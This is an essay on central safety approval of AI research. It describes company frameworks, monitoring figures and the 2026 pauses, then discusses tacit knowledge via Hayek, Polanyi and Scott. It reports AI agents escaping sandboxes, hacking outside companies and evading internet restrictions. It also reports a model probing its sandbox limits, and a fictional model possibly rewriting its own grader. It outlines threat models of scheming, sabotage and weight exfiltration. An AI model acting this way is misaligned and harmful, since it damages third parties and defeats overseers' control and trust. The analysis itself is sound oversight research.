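# Central safety approval of AI research that the approvers cannot observe

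## What is central safety sign-off, and what can the reviewer not see?

Central safety sign-off is a rule that AI research may not start or continue until a body outside the research team has approved it. This central reviewer can be a safety committee inside the company, an outside evaluator or a government office. Medicine, biology and aviation have worked under comparable rules for decades. The issue became pressing for AI in 2026, when companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) were handing more and more of their research to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. In July of that year, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

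One argument for requiring central safety sign-off is that a research team gains from its project's success, while other people may bear the harm. One objection is that the reviewer has to rule on a research workflow without seeing most of it. A research workflow is the whole chain of work behind a result: code, data, training runs, tests, tools, permissions and the daily decisions that join them. The people doing the work have local knowledge, meaning knowledge of its particular circumstances that the reviewer lacks. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which they use but could not fully put into words.

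### One project and its possible checkpoints

Suppose a team at an AI company thinks that its model stops too early on long programming jobs, and wants to train it to keep working. The team first has to secure computing power. It then gathers several thousand programming tasks, writes a grader that scores each attempt, and builds a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment for the model to work in. Next, the team starts a reinforcement learning (RL) run, in which the model attempts the tasks and the training process adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. During the run, the team saves copies of the model and tests them for skill and unwanted behaviour. If the results hold up, the company adds the method to the main training run of its next model. Staff start using that model in their own work, which is called internal deployment, often before any public release. Release to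 customers is the last step, and it may not happen.

A sign-off rule could apply when the team asks for computing power, when it settles the data and the model's permissions, before or during the RL run, before staff use the model, or before customers do. Company policies already name some of these points. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these policies by the evaluation organisation METR, lists evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, and commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The main protection is sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring once staff have the model.

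In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on the most capable models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough in a particular setting. OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

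The timing of a review determines what evidence the reviewer has. When the team asks for computing power, the reviewer has a plan and no results. Just before release, the reviewer has a finished model and many test scores, but the small choices that produced the model were made months earlier. Staged approval is a compromise in which the team must present evidence from each step to get permission for the next. Using much more than a handful of steps would be hard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, so a committee that tried to approve each one would face a growing queue.

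### Writing rules and deciding cases

A central body can write general rules and approve individual cases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, provides for both. One general rule requires safeguards during development for any model at the "Critical" capability threshold, whatever the plans for release. For individual deployment decisions, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

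Someone writing a rule has to know how a whole class of projects tends to go, including projects not yet begun, while someone approving a case has to know the facts of that case. A rule-writer who doesn't know enough can use a management-based rule, which requires an organisation to analyse its own risks and follow its own plan without prescribing the plan's contents. A central body with too many cases can use delegated approval, which lets the research team or a reviewer close to it decide within limits the central body sets.

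A committee inside the company can question researchers in person, but it answers to the same management as they do. An outside body is more independent but usually sees less. A middle option is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may get access to saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. They produce reports that a body with the power to refuse permission could use, but the reports themselves do not grant or refuse it.

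Of the possible approvers, governments have the least settled role. OpenAI has proposed that companies prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

### Why the work goes unseen

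Reviewers cannot see some of the research because nobody recorded it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about the next step. A log shows which step the researcher took, but the options she rejected, and her sense that a training run looked unhealthy before any measurement confirmed it, are recorded only if she wrote them down. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal documents when it tried to measure how much of its research AI performs, so that measurement also depended on what staff had written down.

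Other work is recorded, but reviewers cannot see it, sometimes because it is confidential. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors could read the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the arrangement to deepen. The public may also see less than the assessor does. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence from a report, though not merely because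 a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals weaken its conclusions.

A reviewer can also miss a record because there are too many to read. Anthropic said in September 2026 that an automatic monitor checks every action of the agents on its most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 for more automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in a thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. On those figures, people receive about one case, chosen by software, for every one or two million transcripts.

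Coding agents have probably moved work from unrecorded conversations to logs that someone has to find time to read. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers brought their broken experiments. OpenAI says attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours.

Finally, a person can see the work and still not understand it. One Anthropic employee, describing days when everything breaks, told the company, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Giving the reviewer more access would not help much then, because the researcher has no explanation to pass on. To address this problem, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an examination in which researchers must explain their work to an auditor, without AI help, before the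 work may continue.

### Before the decision and after it

What the reviewer doesn't know can also be divided by timing. Hidden information is what the researcher knows about the work, but the reviewer doesn't, when the reviewer makes the decision. In the project above, the team might know that a good safety score proves little because many of the tests closely resemble tasks from the training data, while the reviewer sees only the score. Sharper questions or a fuller application could reveal this.

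Hidden action is what the researcher does after approval that the reviewer cannot see, and even a candid application does not prevent it. A case that OpenAI disclosed about itself suggests how this could look. On August 7, 2026, the company imposed extra security restrictions on work with Astra, then an unreleased model. Over the following week, computing power for RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI interprets this as researchers moving some of their training and experiments to models outside the restriction. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone broke a rule, and OpenAI could see the shift in its own data. An outside office that had ordered the restriction and then watched only Astra would have concluded that research had slowed far more than it had.

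When agents do the work, the researcher may not know what is happening either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that kept looking for ways around its sandbox limits where earlier models had stopped. The person named on the approval may learn of such an attempt only when a monitor reports it.

### Why approval at release comes too late

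Most safety testing of AI models has focused on the period before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, traces this habit to ordinary products. Crash-testing a car before sale makes sense because the danger comes when customers use it, but an AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. METR described three ways this could happen. Someone may steal the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Employees may secretly misuse the model, or agents may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying their own weights out of the company. Agents could begin doing this during training. A company can end the risks of use by no longer using the model, but once the model is trained, its weights can be stolen even if the company never runs it again.

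METR considered tests before release necessary but insufficient. It also asked companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research devoted *AI Behind Closed Doors* to internal deployment, which they define as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public one, and the company can use it for AI research itself. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports OpenAI's account that employees can give an internally deployed model access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which increases the risk. Stix and colleagues worry most that a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals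 its developers did not intend, will help build its successors. They also worry that a company could gain great power through internal deployment without anyone outside noticing. They expect competition to tempt companies to keep some of their best systems in-house, possibly for the systems' entire working life, in which case a rule that applies at release would never cover them.

In 2025 these claims rested mostly on argument. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence showing whether companies handled their internal models carefully or carelessly. In 2026, during limited internal use of its long-running model, OpenAI saw failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored access for a limited group. The episode shows that METR was right that trouble can start before release.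 But it also counts against simply moving the same approval earlier, because a reviewer who relied on the existing evaluations before internal use would have missed these failures, which were found by monitoring the model in use.

Whether existing law applies inside the company depends partly on its wording. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

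### How much work there is

The companies' own figures for 2026 give a sense of what a reviewer would be trying to follow.

| What the company measured | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code, Anthropic | More than 80% in May 2026; low single digits before February 2025 | Code merged into the company's codebase that Claude wrote |
| AI-led research, Mint on Anthropic | 26% in August 2026; under 1% in February | AI research and development in which Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises |
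| Agents at once, Mint on Anthropic | About 30,000 in August 2026 | Agents doing research and engineering on the most-used internal platform |
| Agent labour, OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 | Agent running time across the research organisation, in eight-hour days |

These numbers are self-reported and measure different things. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all say that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, but this doesn't show how much of their research AI does. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code rewards quantity and almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 26 per cent comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and Anthropic says Claude has not reached the top level in any area it measured. Bodkin and colleagues point out that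 a human can supervise and approve work at the "leads" level without understanding it. Business Today also reports Anthropic's caveats that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its figures leave out some agent use.

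Agents can do a large share of the work while people stay involved. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Outsiders have checked at least one related claim. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speedup to AI. This estimate covers only speed, so the 26 per cent and 30,000 figures still depend on Anthropic's own statements.

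## How do AI companies approve research today?

The leading AI companies have detailed procedures for approving models and much less detailed ones for approving the experiments behind them. The model procedures set out who judges how dangerous a model is and who may allow its use or release. In the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked another company, OpenAI stopped part of its research and examined each job individually before letting it restart. That review is the clearest known case of central approval of AI research.

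### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) works mainly from two documents. A Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests, which estimate whether a model has reached a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the evidence that they work. If the test results are unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study. If it finds the safeguards too weak, it can recommend stronger ones or a more limited deployment. Its recommendations should be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

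Most of these reviews happen before deployment. They cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent for employees only that substantially advances the state of the art. A model gets an earlier review only when OpenAI's forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk during development. If the model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. SAG can't order that halt, because it only advises OpenAI's leadership.

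The board's Safety and Security Committee has a more explicit power to refuse. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reported in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* says the committee exercises this power with the full board, after briefings from the company's leaders. Zico Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, was to lead the committee, whose members also included a retired general and the chief executive of another technology company. The members depend less on OpenAI's management than SAG does, but they rely on it to tell them what is going on. The announced power applies to releases, and it is unclear whether the committee could also stop a training run.

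In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, the company may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must record its reasoning, drawing on SAG's recommendations, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This could help a later reviewer recognise that an approval is out of date. The framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

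By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it does not necessarily see every one.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The new version relies on published roadmaps for safety work and on risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models and the protections against it. In the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient.

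The rewrite also changed what Anthropic must do after a bad assessment. Anthropic had previously committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled this commitment back. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections. It can still stop its own work, as it did later that year, but it no longer has to stop in every case where a risk report finds its safeguards inadequate.

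OpenAI's rules make a narrower allowance for competition. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after it rigorously confirms the facts and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A central reviewer at either company may therefore have to consider what competitors are doing, and the research team knows no more about that than the reviewer does.

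Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, which a governance body within the company must find adequate before general release. That version also extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. The framework provides for a veto over release and some internal use, but not for sign-off on each training run.

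### The incidents and pauses of July to September

The July attack on Hugging Face began when a group of agents escaped the test environment during a test of the models' cyber skills. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI had not named. In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.

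Separately, OpenAI concluded on August 7 that the unreleased Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it paused some Astra work. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run remained on hold. Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The largest run stayed on hold until August 28.

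OpenAI had not finished revising its Preparedness Framework when the possible Critical finding arose. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026. The people deciding which Astra work could continue therefore had to work out the standard while applying it.

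Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had breached real organisations' systems. In August, the company nevertheless said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training.

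OpenAI's second pause followed on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and the human review team received it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IT之家 reports that the pause lasted 11 days, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* dates the restart to October 1. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model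 involved.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. That is fair, but the safety case for the September run was partly right. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring worked as assumed and OpenAI found out within minutes. The written case also gave the company a specific claim to test before restarting. However, OpenAI had not settled well enough who should stop the run and on what evidence.

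### The review of individual workloads

The July shutdown stopped many workloads at OpenAI, the company's term for research jobs such as an RL experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly quickly restored a limited and more secure way to execute code. It then reviewed each workload individually to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

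Over the following weeks, OpenAI turned its demands on teams into more general requirements. Jobs that ran code written by a model, or other untrusted code, needed a stronger sandbox, as did software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. Riskier jobs needed enough separation from the internet that a single breach would not be enough to reach it. OpenAI also required monitoring for RL training and evaluations that used tools, if the model was at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, it required monitoring for any use with tools.

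The strictest security standard applied to work with Astra or models built for cybersecurity, and to all other cyber-related jobs. Some Astra training and evaluations already met it by August 18, but OpenAI had not yet moved a "significant number" of workloads to more secure environments. Safety and alignment research got priority, so the shutdown caused less delay to the work needed to end it.

Before proceeding with the largest RL run, OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller training runs about how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. For most other workloads, the published requirements concern the computing environment: what the code can reach, which privileges it has, and whether it is monitored. A central security team can inspect these things without knowing why a researcher chose a particular grader or dataset. The review is therefore good evidence that a company can centrally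 approve containment measures, but much weaker evidence that reviewers could judge the research itself.

OpenAI says that meeting the new standards required substantial engineering and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a total for either. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which excludes staff time and postponed experiments. Some of the time lost on Astra work seems to have gone into extra work elsewhere, since OpenAI's figures on computing power show researchers switching to less restricted models in August.

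Outsiders can't judge how well the review worked, because OpenAI hasn't published how many workloads it examined, how many it refused, how long decisions took or how often reviewers changed their minds. It also hasn't said how many workloads had a real security problem and how many were safe but had to wait anyway. The refusal rate alone would be hard to interpret, since a low rate could mean that the workloads were already safe, that teams fixed them before applying, or that reviewers approved nearly everything.

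Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research workload in which a model acts as an agent. When a researcher starts a job, a central service called Control Room gives it an identity number, and the job can get output from a model only while that number is authorised. This makes the approval partly enforceable, because OpenAI can cut off a job's access to models without relying on the researcher's code to shut the job down.

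The company built it that way because research workloads are decentralised and change often. Frequent change also makes approval harder, since a job may no longer match its safety case a week later. Raj's report does not name the body that approves safety cases or explain when a changed job needs a new safety case. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has given no figures on how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many false alarms led to a stop.

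### How delay grows near capacity

Even without OpenAI's review times, the simplest model of a queue shows why they matter. Suppose a committee can complete ten reviews a day on average. The average time from request to decision, including the review, is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both quantities are numbers per day. With eight requests a day, the answer is 1 / (10 − 8), or half a day.

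| Requests per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of requests waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

Moving from 8 requests a day to 9.9 adds less than a quarter to the workload but makes the average decision take 20 times as long. At 80 per cent of capacity, the committee has quiet hours to catch up after a difficult case, but at 99 per cent it has almost none, so one slow review delays every request behind it. If ten or more requests arrive each day, the backlog and the average wait keep growing.

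The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). It also assumes one queue, one reviewer (or a committee that takes one case at a time), and rates that stay the same long enough for the queue to settle. Real committees differ from this. If every review took the same time, for example, the ten-day average at 9.9 requests would fall to about five days, but the delay would still rise steeply near capacity.

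Refusals can lengthen the wait, because many refused teams fix the problem and apply again. Suppose eight new requests arrive each day and one review in ten leads to a new application. The average request then takes a full day to get final approval, instead of half a day. If one review in five does, the eight new requests generate ten reviews a day, which is all the committee can handle. A strict reviewer therefore needs more staff than a lenient one, or clearer rules that help teams get the application right the first time.

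In July, many of OpenAI's jobs also stopped at once rather than coming up for review in a steady stream. Suppose 100 stopped jobs are waiting, the committee completes ten reviews a day, and eight new requests arrive daily. The backlog shrinks by two jobs a day and takes about 50 days to clear. Reviewing safety research first helps those teams but makes the others wait longer. A company could reduce the number of reviews by approving a secure environment once and letting many similar jobs use it. OpenAI's migration of workloads to new environments may have had some of this effect.

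### Safeguards missing inside the companies

Approval rules do little if the safeguards they require are not running. At a briefing in Washington on September 29, Alan Chan, a research fellow at the AI policy think tank GovAI, said that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, October 2, 2026). Chan suspected that disabled cyber safeguards and too little adversarial testing may have contributed to some of the year's incidents, but he did not say which. He also doubted that the tests companies publish before a release reflect how they have used the model internally.

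Both companies had acknowledged part of this. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and its later report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic said its models had run without the monitoring and classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests) that it uses on public versions. These statements predate Chan's remarks and concern particular tests, so they neither confirm nor answer his broader claim about internal use.

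Testers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards. They learn little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to try, and the Preparedness Framework calls for versions that almost never refuse such tasks. But this only justifies removing refusals, not the monitoring of what the model does. Before August, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered its highest-risk work. The July attack began in an evaluation, which was neither. A reviewer who had checked that every project followed the monitoring rules could have approved the test and still missed the danger.

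California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since questioned whether OpenAI's management wanted strict rules. In the state's November lawsuit, he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reports. No court has yet tested these allegations. The two pauses and OpenAI's decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, are evidence that its management will sometimes accept delay for safety, although the first pause came only after the agents had broken into other companies' systems.

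## What do researchers know that reviewers do not, and how is it lost?

A team that applies for approval has to condense months of work into a few pages, and the reviewer may read only a summary of those pages. Some of what the team knows is never written down, and some is out of date before anyone reads it. Scholars of markets, firms and governments described similar losses long before AI companies had safety committees. Several wanted to explain why central plans fail, so their arguments need some care when applied to decisions about other people's safety.

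### A fictional application

The following example is invented. The team from the first section, which wants its model to keep working on long programming jobs, asks its company's safety committee for permission to start the full RL run. The model will use tools to run code, edit files and install software packages. A short pilot run has gone well. Three people on the team each know something the committee does not.

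| Subject | What the team wrote | What one person in the team knows |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | In the pilot, the share of tasks solved rose from 41 to 58 per cent. | A researcher finds some of the successful attempts oddly short. She has read about a dozen and can't yet say what is wrong with them. |
| Shared service | The sandbox has no internet connection. The model installs packages from an internal library. | An engineer knows that another team runs the library, and that it fetches missing packages from the internet. |
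| Permissions | The model can change files only in its own workspace. | A second engineer wrote this line before the pilot. During the pilot he let the job change the grader's files so that he could fix a fault, and he hasn't yet withdrawn the permission. |

Nobody has lied, but together the three facts suggest that the model may be rewriting its own grader, which would explain the short successes, and that it has an indirect route to the internet. The team hasn't drawn this conclusion either, because each person knows only one of the facts.

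### What the researcher notices

The researcher's unease about the short attempts is the hardest of the three to put on a form, because she can't explain it even to herself. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) argued that people know many things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even be wrong about how she does it. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to learn to recognise it at the bedside. He thought a skilled person relies on many small clues while attending to the whole they form. Focusing on the clues themselves gets in the way, as when a batsman looks at his bat instead of the ball and loses the stroke.

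Polanyi drew on an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to anticipate the shocks but named the wrong syllables when questioned. A researcher who has to justify her unease on a form may likewise give a reason that isn't the real one. The committee could then refute that reason and dismiss a sound warning.

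This shows that people can know things they can't explain, but not that a particular hunch is right or has to remain a hunch. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify parts of a skill, though he thought such studies were always incomplete. If the researcher had a day to read more attempts, she might find the cause.

The committee could also have a reviewer sit beside the researcher while she goes through the attempts. The reviewer may learn more this way than from extra boxes on the form. Similarly, Polanyi noted that a witness may fail to recognise someone from a photograph and still pick him out of an identification parade. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film that showed him walking.

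### What fits on a form

By contrast, the engineer could have described the shared library in one sentence. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, help explain why he didn't. They call knowledge "specific" when it is hard to transfer and "general" when it is easy. They count a transfer as complete only when the recipient understands the knowledge well enough to act on it, so buying a physics textbook doesn't count as acquiring the knowledge in it.

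Before something goes wrong, nobody knows which fact will matter. To be sure of including it, the team would have to pass on many more facts, most of which the reviewer would never use. Jensen and Meckling argue that the effort of transferring all these facts is what counts. In hindsight, people often notice only the one missing fact, which looks as if it would have been easy to pass on. Suppose the fictional job depends on 40 internal services, each with a few peculiarities. The library fetches missing packages, which is one peculiarity among perhaps a hundred. A form could include a question about whether any service used by the job connects to the internet, but somebody has to think of that question first, and people often do so only after an incident.

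Even a team with perfectly honest and articulate members will leave things out. How much it should leave out depends on how much a better decision is worth. A company reviewing a possible route from its sandbox to the internet could reasonably spend far more time on explanation than a head office reviewing a stationery budget.

### What a summary keeps

The application that reaches the committee may reduce the pilot to two percentages. Hayek (1945) explained what such figures leave out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argued against central planning of the economy. He accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although someone would still have to choose them. But he thought that no central body could have the knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that is idle for part of the day, a worker's unused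 skill or a half-empty cargo ship.

He argued that statistics can't carry this knowledge to the centre because statisticians produce them by ignoring small differences between things, and those differences may matter in the particular case. The application's 58 per cent figure, for example, includes honest and rigged solutions without distinguishing them. Jensen and Meckling agree about statistics but add that people can send such knowledge in other forms, though doing so takes time and resources. The committee could ask for 50 of the successful attempts, chosen at random, and read them.

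A summary can also change the work it describes. *Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) compares government records to abridged maps that include only what interests the officials who use them. In Scott's account, early modern European states came close to reducing their forests to one number, the yearly revenue from timber. Officials left out the leaves that fed cattle, the bark used in medicines, and nearly every other use local people made of the forest. When a state acts on such a map, it can remake the land to match. A land register drawn up for tax purposes, for example, creates a system of ownership once its categories have the force of law. Something similar could happen at an AI company if approval came to depend on one safety score, because teams would design their work around it.

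Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for knowledge that comes only from practical experience. His best example of how much an organisation needs it is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers can almost halt production by following every rule exactly, because production depends on improvisations that nobody has written down.

Scott's book is weaker evidence that central review must fail. The disasters he studies, such as collective farming in the Soviet Union, required four things together: simplified records, overconfidence in scientific planning, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist it. A company safety committee has simplified records and perhaps a little of the overconfidence, but not the other two. Scott regards simplification by itself as an ordinary tool of government that has also made public health measures and relief for the poor possible.

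He even gives an example in which rearranging the work to make inspection easier produced a better result. Beekeepers once had to drive off the bees to get at the honey, and often destroyed the colony. The modern hive has vertical frames that let a keeper check the colony and take only as much honey as it can spare. OpenAI made a comparable change when it required research jobs to get their model output through one central service.

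### What the team keeps back, and what changes meanwhile

The researcher also has a reason to keep quiet about the short attempts. If she mentions them, the committee may spend a week investigating while another team gets the computing power. She can leave them out without lying, and tell herself that a dozen attempts prove nothing, which is partly true.

Jensen and Meckling criticise Hayek for assuming that people with the relevant knowledge would use their power to decide properly. Those people have aims of their own, and employees soon notice when their employer rewards something other than what it claims to want. A stricter committee can make this worse by giving people more to lose by being candid. La Porte, a political scientist who contributed to *NASA Cultures* (2006), a set of studies published by the US space agency, found that organisations that run dangerous systems reliably are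 unusually willing to reward people for finding and reporting errors, without assigning blame.

The line about permissions went wrong in a different way. It was true when the engineer wrote it, but then it went out of date. Hayek thought central planning would be much easier if planners could fix their plans for long periods. In practice, he said, firms keep running by making constant small adjustments, such as switching suppliers when one fails to deliver. The engineer's temporary permission was one such adjustment. He fixed the grader the same afternoon, whereas a request to the committee would have stopped the pilot. And if the committee takes ten days to decide, as in the busiest case of the earlier queue example, even a perfect application describes the job as it was ten days ago. For facts like this one, a program that reads the job's current permissions would be more reliable than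 anything the team could write.

### Why prices do not solve the problem here

Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make decisions that depend on local circumstances. But that man also needs to know how his decisions affect everyone else, and Hayek argued that prices provide this information. If a source of tin fails, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and tens of thousands of people use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know why it has become scarce.

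Prices also discourage bad decisions. Jensen and Meckling point out that an owner who makes one loses money when the value of his property falls. They add that this deterrent fails when someone else bears the harm, as with pollution.

Safety review has no obvious counterpart to the price of tin. If ten teams each open a small route from their sandboxes to the internet, the eleventh sees no rising price that would lead it to be more careful. A team whose agents break into another company's systems also doesn't bear most of the damage. Hayek's argument is therefore good evidence that a central reviewer will lack important knowledge, but much weaker evidence that teams would make good decisions about risk if the reviewer left them alone. A company could try to create a price by charging teams for the risks they run, or an insurer could charge the company, but someone would first have to estimate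 the risk, which requires the same local knowledge that the reviewer lacks.

### The Challenger launch decision

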